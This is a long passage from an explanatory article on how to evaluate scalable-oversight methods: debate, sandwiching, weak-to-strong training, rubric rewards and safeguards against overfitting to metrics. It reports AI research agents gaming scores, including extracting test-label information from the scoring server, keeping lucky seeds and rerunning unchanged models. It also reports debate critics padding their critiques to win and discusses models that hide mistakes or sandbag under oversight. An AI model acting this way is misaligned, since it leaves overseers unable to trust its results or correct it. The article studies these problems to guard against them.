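### What overall accuracy leaves out

The nine-task study also tested open consultancy, where judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate where one side had chosen its own answer, judges were much better at noticing when that answer was wrong, but slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

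Whether debate raises or lowers the judges' overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that judges accept 95% of right answers and reject 20% of wrong ones with a consultant, and accept 88% and reject 45% with a debate. If the model is right 75% of the time, debate raises the judges' accuracy from 76% to 77%. If it is right 95% of the time, debate lowers their accuracy from 91% to 86%. In both cases, debate reduces the share of wrong answers that judges accept from 80% to 55%. A lab that wants to avoid rewarding mistakes in training may therefore prefer debate even where it lowers overall accuracy, but it can only see this benefit if the study reports results for right and wrong answers separately.

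### Newer studies with human judges

Two recent studies had people judge debates without hiding a text from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19, those with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% in accuracy, while skeptics who had initially misjudged the claims gained 4.7%.

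In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. They first chose between two statements, then went through one of several procedures and chose again. In the main debate condition, participants read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

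| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but doubt alone could explain part of it. The debate group began below chance, so its score would have risen to 50% if the debate had only made people doubt their first answer and guess. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so that score could also be chance. The consultancy group started about 10 points higher and had less to gain from doubt. The difference between the two final scores is also within sampling error.

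Combining several people's judgments, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Language-model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite significant. Both models had far more background knowledge of the topics than the laypeople did, so they were poor substitutes for them.

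### Non-experts who specify a website

Supervising a model includes telling it what you want as well as judging its answers. In the website study by Zhou and colleagues, non-experts describe what they want by answering a tree of easy questions, and the protocol calls for an expert to score the resulting requirements document. The researchers chose to score requirements instead of finished websites because reviewing code takes more expertise, and bugs would have made it hard to tell whether the model had understood the user.

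In the main runs, a language model did the expert's job, using target documents based on real websites. The table shows the share of the target's requirements that each method met:

| Model | Coding tool that asks nothing | Ordinary chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

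The 54% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is Gemini's gain over ordinary chat, which did worse with Gemini than asking the user nothing. Gemini's gain over the coding tool is 19%, and Claude's is under 4%. The Gemini runs also used another model, o4-mini, to keep the tree of questions up to date, because Gemini had trouble with the format.

The simulated user knew the entire target document, and the score rose as this user answered more questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking more questions rather than from asking them in a tree. A lab could separate the two effects by running ordinary chat with the same number of questions.

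The improvement carried over to finished websites. Sites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from documents made with the questions had an automated score of 0.656, compared with 0.338 for sites built from documents made without them.

### Assistance and training

In all of these comparisons, the technique helps people make better decisions or write better documents while they use it, but it doesn't change the model. Bowman's assistant still scored 57.2% on MMLU when it answered directly, however well people did with its help. To get a better model, a lab has to train on the improved judgments and then test the model without the technique.

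Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned a reward when the judge agreed. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation, except in a separate run where they trained on them directly to find out how good the model could get.

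| What the reward came from | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, a gain of only 2 points. The figure would be 76% if the gap were measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, as it usually is for PGR.

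Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the results after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps with debate than with the judge alone, where it fell while the reward kept rising. A lab without correct answers to check against could not tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more to it than a 2-point difference in peak accuracy.

The experiment measures the effects of training and critique separately. The accuracy of the solutions measures the effect of training on the model, and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones measures how much the critique helped. That ability declined steadily without a critic and held up with one, which helps explain why the model kept its accuracy.

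In early debate runs without a word limit, however, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

### A checklist for readers

Someone who reads a report of such an experiment can ask:

- How accurate are the labelers alone, the model alone with the best available prompting, and a person who accepts every answer the model gives? A technique should beat all three. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.
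- Did every group have the same time and information? Khan and colleagues limited debates and consultancies to 900 words each, so that debate couldn't win by telling the judge more. If a technique takes labelers an extra ten minutes, the comparison group should get ten more minutes too.
- Had anyone used the test questions before? Bowman and colleagues had tried out their procedure on the same sets that their test questions came from, and said so. Khan and colleagues kept the questions for their human test apart from those in the practice rounds.
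- How did the researchers choose the participants? Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 judges before the test, based on how well they agreed with others and explained their choices. This avoids selecting people by the correct answers, but it still means that the 88% describes careful, practiced judges.
- How often were people wrong when they felt sure? In Khan's debates, judgments with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. In Carro's study, even those with at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time, and they made up little more than a quarter of the total.
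- Does the report give separate results for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong?
- Does the score belong to a person using the technique or to a model trained with it? If it belongs to a trained model, look for a comparison with the same amount of ordinary training, and check whether the researchers used gold labels to decide when to stop.

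## Keeping the metric valid once people and agents optimize for it

Suppose the lab with the bridge reports keeps its experts' labels on a server that no training run can reach. Researchers train a model, send its answers to the server, get a score back and decide what to try next. The labels never enter the training data, but they still shape the model through the researchers' choices. The researchers keep the run whose random seed (the number that sets the run's random choices) scored best, drop methods that scored badly, and build the next method around whatever seemed to help.

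Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three errors in this process. Picking the highest of several scores favors candidates that got lucky. Testing over many rounds makes it likely that at least one useless change will pass. And if later candidates build on earlier scores, they gradually adapt to the particular items in the test. Only the third error comes from reusing items. Ordinary statistical corrections can handle the first two if the lab knows how many tests it ran.

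### How much luck can add

Suppose that 20 methods would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and the lab scores all of them on the same 100 questions. For any two methods, there are on average 21 questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The best of the 20 scores will then exceed 70% by about

1.87 × √(d / 2n) = 1.87 × √(0.21 / 200) ≈ 0.06

where d is the share of questions on which two methods differ, n is the number of questions, and 1.87 is the average of the highest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve. The lab sees 76% and thinks it has found a better method. If the labelers score 60% and the supervised ceiling is 80%, luck has raised the winner's PGR from 0.50 to 0.80. On another 100 questions, the winner would score about 70% again. The more alike the methods are, the smaller this effect. If two methods differ on only 4 questions, the winner looks 2.6 points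 too good.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this fault in their own software, which searches for the best statistical model for a table of data. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while two competing programs used the test data only once. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the comparison, the share of datasets on which their software won fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of this drop, and most of the rest came from unequal computing time. The scores had been only 0.27 points too high, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted, because candidates tested on the same rows have mostly the same chance errors. But the median dataset in the original comparison had about 5,600 test rows, and chance errors would be roughly seven times larger with 100 expert-labeled items.

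Reusing a test often does less harm than theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine learning tasks, then checked the results on data the agents had never queried. Agents that were told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A fresh agent could also largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description. Bertran and colleagues think this explains why the gains were mostly real, since such a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a test.

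Their agents did overfit when they could access the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the unused data. The validation sets were also large, with at least 5,000 items. For 50 attempts on 5,000 items, Bertran and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the score is within 2.4 points of its true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. With 200 expert-labeled items, these margins grow to 12 and 23 points.

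### Agents that research weak-to-strong training

AI agents make selection effects more important because they can try hundreds of methods in a few days. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model (Qwen3-4B-Base) with only a weak model's labels (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat). The agents shared findings and code, and could send a method's predictions to a server that returned the method's PGR.

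The agents raised the PGR on chat preferences from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

Lucky selection alone could hardly explain such a large jump. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set. They therefore applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks, changing only numerical settings. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse, because it relied on the untrained student's own judgments, which are much weaker on code.

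The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which showed a 0.5-point gain that could be noise, is weaker evidence about the agents' best method than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement says the trial used their most effective method, but the technical report says it used one with a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. It's unclear how the method that reached 0.97 would have done.

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the datasets that revealed the right label, some kept whichever random seed scored best, and some extracted information about the test labels from the scoring server. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

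Limiting submissions did little to stop agents from gaming the metric. It worked only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Testing on data from a different distribution did not reliably expose the tricks. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also scored well on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to detect them.

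### Agents that fix alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to fix one of ten kinds of misbehavior in a small open model. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed, as a fraction. The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved got zero overall.

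This design closed several loopholes from April. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read each method's code before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Agents also had to write up each method before they knew its score. After the runs, another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

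The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following. But its tests were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten winning methods reduced instruction following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Reward hacking here means exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used these hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmarks were no longer an independent test of the chosen method.

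Petri is an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation. The chosen methods improved the Petri score for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Using several benchmarks mattered because gains on one did not always carry over to the others. When a team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the suite's two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

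For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already showed nearly all the improvement. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, although the margin of about ±0.6 on each score could hide a small difference. The higher-ranked methods' extra gains on the leaderboard may mostly come from fitting the benchmarks, or Petri may be too coarse to show them. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

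The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

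In Anthropic's summary, the difference looks especially large for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six researchers' ideas, though, and the summary also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human idea.

Experts had little direct influence on any of these scores. People designed the benchmarks, and the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one. After that, fixed rules and language models did the scoring. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge of methods that another Claude model had invented. If Claude models tend to mistake smooth evasion for honesty, agents could train a model to evade smoothly, and it would probably pass the audit.

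People decided what each benchmark counts as deception, so their judgment still matters, although the first version of the paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. Another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), refers more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The results are good evidence that the models' measured behavior improved, but weaker evidence that experts reading the models' answers would find them more honest.

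In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimized the Petri score directly in this test, so Petri was no longer a separate audit.

### Training on experts' rubrics

A lab may also decide to train on its experts' judgments directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the version that Yang, Guo and colleagues used in *Rubric Dropout*, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

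R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if a judge finds that the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, this is ordinary training with verifiable rewards.

Rubrics extend such training to tasks without a single checkable answer, and they allow partial credit. For the question about trucks, a rubric might give 5 points for the right verdict, 3 for citing page 51 and 2 for explaining that it overrides page 4. A bare "no" scores 0.5 and a fully explained "no" scores 1, so the model can learn to explain its verdict as well as get it right.

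*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which combining rubrics with checkable answers did better than using either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can also penalize bad reasoning that leads to the right result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, with guidance from subject-matter experts.

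This may suit a company that mainly wants a better product. But the project then no longer tests whether labelers could have managed without the experts, and the model may raise the rubric score in ways the experts did not intend.

In the medical consultations studied in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the model's coverage of the rubric by five points, but its score for appropriateness, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and a judge from another model family preferred them in nearly all. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a large reversal. Their judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

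Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted rubric criteria by the aspect of quality they measure and found that some aspects got worse as the total score rose. If eight criteria concern what an answer should mention and one concerns clarity, the model can gain more by adding material than by writing clearly. Improving an aspect that no criterion measures earns no reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training, which should help with those it can find.

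The judges in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how often physicians would prefer the untrained model's answers. To find out, a lab has to ask physicians, ideally ones who didn't write the rubrics. They would compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric and without knowing which is which. Asking the original physicians for new rubrics may not be enough, because they may forget to penalize padding again.

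### Safeguards

The lab should keep its final test separate from the items used in development, and run it only once researchers have stopped changing the method. If several candidates remain, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the shortlist and scoring those candidates on separate items. The procedure repeatedly splits these items in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and measures performance on the other. The average across splits estimates how well this way of choosing works on new questions. In the paper's experiments, reporting the winner's score instead could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

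A lab that can't collect new test items for every decision can reuse the old ones and reveal less about the results. In the method by Sun, Zeng and colleagues, researchers or agents learn only whether a candidate replaced the current system, and the evidence required grows with each round. In experiments with 2,000 or 10,000 test items, the method reduced the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero.

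With a small expert test, the method reliably promotes only candidates with a large advantage. Suppose the test has 200 items, two systems differ on 20% of them, and the lab accepts a 5% risk of any false promotion. A single candidate in the first round then needs a true advantage of about 10 points to pass reliably, according to the researchers' formula. In round 20, with eight candidates per round and three earlier promotions, it needs about 24 points. A test of this size can therefore support a few decisions but not a long search.

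Next, the lab should test the winning method on new datasets from sources not used in development. For the bridge project, these might be tunnel reports from another engineering firm. Researchers should fix the method's settings beforehand, because tuning them on the new data would repeat the selection process.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) shows why this should be routine. On the same task, segmenting recordings of Quran recitation, one agent kept to general methods even when they lowered its score, while another memorized the examples it was scored on. The best program was still about ten times better than the existing system on new recordings, so a fresh test can also confirm that a large gain is real.

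The lab also needs a second, different kind of measure that can fall when the main score rises for the wrong reason. When Chen and colleagues had agents fix all ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6. But it refused too many harmless requests, so a separate measure of refusals disqualified it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that a candidate can also raise its average by damaging one important part of the task. Reporting results separately for each kind of question would reveal this.

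After these automatic checks, experts who took no part in the project should compare randomly drawn outputs of the winning model and the baseline without knowing which model produced which. Anthropic recommends that people inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results, since a shortcut can also produce a good answer. If the experts find a problem and the lab changes the method, the reviewed outputs become development data, and the next version needs a new review.

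The lab should keep a record of every attempt, including abandoned methods, extra seeds and repeated submissions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a score of 76% came from one try or was the best of 20. With 150 equally good methods instead of 20, the lucky gain in the earlier example would grow from 6 points to almost 9. The lab should also record which results replace which. Zhang and Zhao left a later rerun beside their original results without marking it, and merging the two sets raised their software's apparent win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%. The software had hardly changed, but its competitors had run on a busier machine.

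## What the metric can show once models surpass the experts

Careful handling can keep labels faithful to the experts' judgment, but it can't make them more accurate than that judgment. Models already outscore the specialists on the GPQA benchmark. Sandwiching tests whether a technique lets laypeople train a model to an expert's standard. Its results are useful here only if the same technique will later let experts train a model that surpasses them.

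Cotra stated conditions for this inference. Researchers must keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools that help the labelers, and similar tools must work in several fields and for labelers of different abilities. She then saw no particular reason why the tools would stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. The inference needs four premises:

- The technique doesn't depend on what the experts know. If a doctor wrote the questions that laypeople ask a medical model, nobody could write such questions for medicine that no doctor understands.
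- The model is only a little better than its supervisors. Cotra's argument covers a small step past the best people, and a large one is a longer extrapolation.
- The model behaves the same whether or not anyone can check its work. A model that hides mistakes only when it can get away with it would pass every sandwiching experiment, just as one that underperforms deliberately can distort the supervised ceiling.
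- Experts will make the same kinds of mistake about stronger models that laypeople make about current ones. Laypeople often lack a fact that someone can look up for them, while experts may lack a concept that nobody has.

The debate experiments give a reason to doubt the last premise. Debate helped judges who were missing a text much more than judges who could see the whole problem but couldn't solve it. Experience from real products doesn't support the premise either, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

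### Objections to Cotra's draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, commented on Cotra's proposal before she published it. Yudkowsky's main concern was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. The model contained a lot of medical knowledge, but people couldn't locate it or make the model apply it. He had more hope for research into the model's internals than for better training signals from outside.

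He did think sandwiching could lead to an important problem, which is how to use a system that is better than people at finding convincing answers without being fooled by it. Researchers could develop a method with people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check the result. But he added that this works only if the researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system.

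Yudkowsky also listed ways a later system might differ from the one in the experiment. It might understand human psychology well enough to manipulate its supervisors. Its developers might optimize it much harder. It might change the world so that it faces situations unlike those in its training. He didn't consider such experiments useless, but he wanted researchers to state which conditions held in the experiment and might be necessary for its result.

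Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasized human supervision because the problem is concrete and progress is easy to recognize. She conceded that her projects did not directly address a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. She expected milder versions of this behavior to appear first, which would give researchers something to study.

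Hubinger objected to the focus on useful tasks. He argued that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and he wanted researchers to work on getting it to answer truthfully instead. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would lead people to correct errors they can already see, and that the interesting part is getting a model to add to what people know. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and became more convinced, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

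A reader later asked Cotra whether she had changed her mind, since she had argued in a newer post that methods resembling some of these projects would probably lead to an AI takeover. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching, and that she had deliberately assumed naive safety methods in the newer post. She thought carefully constructed versions of debate and similar techniques could make a significant difference, and that sandwiching could test them.

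Experiments could settle parts of these disagreements:

| Question | Possible experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a technique carry over to other fields and other labelers? | Repeat it on several tasks with labelers of several levels | Tasks beyond every expert |
| Does it survive harder optimization? | Train for longer and watch the expert score | More optimization than anyone has tried |
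| Does it catch a model that hides its mistakes? | Train a model to hide known mistakes and see whether labelers find them | Ways of hiding that the researchers didn't think of |
| Does looking inside a model work better than improving the training signal? | Try both on the same tasks | Which will work on much stronger models |

A lab could test the extrapolation by keeping the gap between labelers and model constant while raising the level of both. High school students might supervise a model at the level of an undergraduate, undergraduates one at the level of a graduate student, and graduate students one at the level of a professor. If the technique closes about 60% of the gap each time, the lab can reasonably expect a similar result one level up, but it should expect less if the share falls from 60% to 50% to 40%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites related work by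 Engels and colleagues, who studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap.

### Testing without better experts

Cotra also suggested three ways to test a technique when no person outperforms the model. Her example is a model that picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts.

In one test, analysts supervise one copy of the model and ordinary people supervise another, using the same tools. If the tools make individual expertise unnecessary, the two copies should behave alike. But they would also behave alike if the tools misled both groups in the same way.

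Another test compares the model the analysts supervised with one trained on how stocks performed over the following year. Cotra favored using such later outcomes as a check during research but was wary of relying on them for training, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors that record them.

Her most speculative suggestion was to build tools for looking inside AlphaGo Zero and see whether professional Go players learn anything new from them. If they do, analysts could use the same tools to see why the model picks a stock and whether it is performing as well as it can. Go players can test a new idea on the board, but the analysts would have to trust that the tools work equally well on the stock model and that the model isn't hiding anything from them.

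### When the model is right and the label is wrong

Expert labels can still be useful after a model outperforms the experts. Random errors in the labels only shrink the measured differences between models, but when experts share a mistake, a model that repeats it can score higher than a better model.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a speech recognition model has learned a benchmark's quirks. The test uses passages where the reference transcript contradicts the recording, and measures how often the model reproduces the transcript's error. A model that often repeats these errors has probably learned the benchmark's quirks. A lab can run the same test on any expert labels it has found to be wrong.

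The lab can look for wrong labels among the model's disagreements with the experts. As the model improves, a larger share of these disagreements are expert errors. Suppose experts are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated to the model's. A model that is right 70% of the time will be right in only 21% of its disagreements with the experts. That share rises to 50% for a model that is right 90% of the time, and to 84% for one that is right 98% of the time.

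The lab can measure this share through *blind re-adjudication*. New experts answer the disputed questions again, without seeing the old label or the model's answer. The lab mixes in a random sample of undisputed questions, so the experts can't tell which are which. Here is how this might go for 500 questions about bridge reports, where the model matches the labels on 440, or 88%:

| | Questions | Reviewed | Model right | Label right |
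|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and label disagree | 60 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Model and label agree | 440 | 88 | 86 | 86 |

The lab reviewed a fifth of the agreements and found 86 correct, which implies about 430 correct agreements in total. The model is therefore right on about 466 questions (36 + 430), or 93.2%, and the labels are right on about 454, or 90.8%.

If the lab had reviewed only the disagreements, it would have scored the model at 95.2%, because it would have counted the shared mistakes as correct. Reviewing only disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. It also gives that model an advantage over models whose disagreements nobody has reviewed.

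The example doesn't yet prove that the model is better than the labels. Chance could explain a 36 to 24 split, and the lab would need around 100 disagreements with the same ratio to rule it out. The estimate of shared mistakes is also rough, because two errors in 88 are compatible with anything from about 3 to 35 errors among the 440 agreements.

*TalkTag* (2026) reports a small real case involving a model that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech. In a blinded review of all 44 test-set disagreements between the model and the expert labels, reviewers accepted both versions in 20 cases and preferred the model's in 5. The review raised the model's score on the 87 utterances that contained errors from 66.7% to 82.8%. Most of the labels the reviewers questioned were acceptable, but not the only acceptable annotation. The review did not cover cases where the model and the labels agreed.

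Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 results where a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with an established one. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers did not change any results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had applied it only to the disputed samples. Results that agree can also be wrong. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, a study of eye scans, senior graders reclassified 12 cases of disagreement and one of agreement.

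Reviewers who can see a reference solution or another review may defer to it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 model answers that graders had rejected, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. They could see the reference solution and a preliminary review by an AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. On 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault on the other 22, or 11% of the 196. That is good agreement, but the AI's review may have contributed to it.

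In a blind review, new experts may repeat the old experts' mistake. The lab can add a second round, where the experts read the arguments for both answers without knowing which came from the model. If the model's argument cites page 51, the experts can check that page and correct themselves. If it rests on reasoning they can't follow, the lab won't know whether experts who changed their minds learned something or were misled.

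### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can settle a question, but several can each give part of the answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to score a model using such judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the lab picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" provides a normal gold label, and a "no" rules out one option. The lab then takes the questions with a "no" and finds the share q on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The model's estimated accuracy is

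A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. The model therefore picks the ruled-out option on a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of the questions, and setting this equal to 1 − q gives the formula. With four options and a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

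The estimate is correct on average, but a rule-out carries less information than a full label. For a model with accuracy A on questions with K options, matching the precision of n full labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n rule-outs. That is nearly four times as many in the example, and 71 times as many for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, where it scored 78.0% when graded against all the gold labels. Estimates from 300 rule-outs averaged 77.0% over three runs but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining full labels with a larger number of rule-outs gave 78.0%, with an estimated error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the full labels alone. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, rule-outs alone were almost useless, with an estimated error of 16.5 points.

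The researchers also used rule-outs to guide two programs that search for better ways to organize a model's work. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but for each program the researchers tried two versions of the rule-out score and reported the one that performed better.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated every rule-out from a known answer, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show that specialists can reliably tell when a case is outside their field. If specialists fail to recognize 16% of the cases in their own field, about 5% of the rule-outs in the four-option example will be false, and the estimate for the model that is 70% accurate will drop to 61%.

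The method is also limited by the specialists' combined knowledge. If they never made mistakes, asking all K of them would identify the answer by elimination. Asking one at random saves their time, and the lab doesn't need to find a doctor who knows everything. But if a patient had a disease new to medicine, every specialist would say "no", and a lab that asked only one would not notice that the right answer was missing from the list.

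### Training evaluators on easier problems

When people can judge easy problems but not hard ones, a lab can train an evaluator on the easy problems and hope that it also works on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on competition mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5 without access to the answers. They expected it to work on the harder problems because checking a solution is often easier than writing one.

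*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for that idea. When three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that accepted every step would only have matched the share written correctly, but on problems where most steps are wrong, a judge could also beat that share by rejecting every step.

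Training with the evaluator's scores improved Sun's model almost entirely on easier problems. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or about three more problems out of 262.

Using the evaluator to choose among finished solutions worked better. In a programming test, a 34-billion-parameter model and its evaluator both learned only from introductory problems. The model fully solved 3.3% of the harder, interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the number solved rose from none to 3 out of 100.

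The mathematics experiment still relied partly on known answers to hard problems. The researchers used accuracy on validation problems from all five difficulty levels to choose which version of each trained model to keep. A lab couldn't do this if its hard problems had no known answers.

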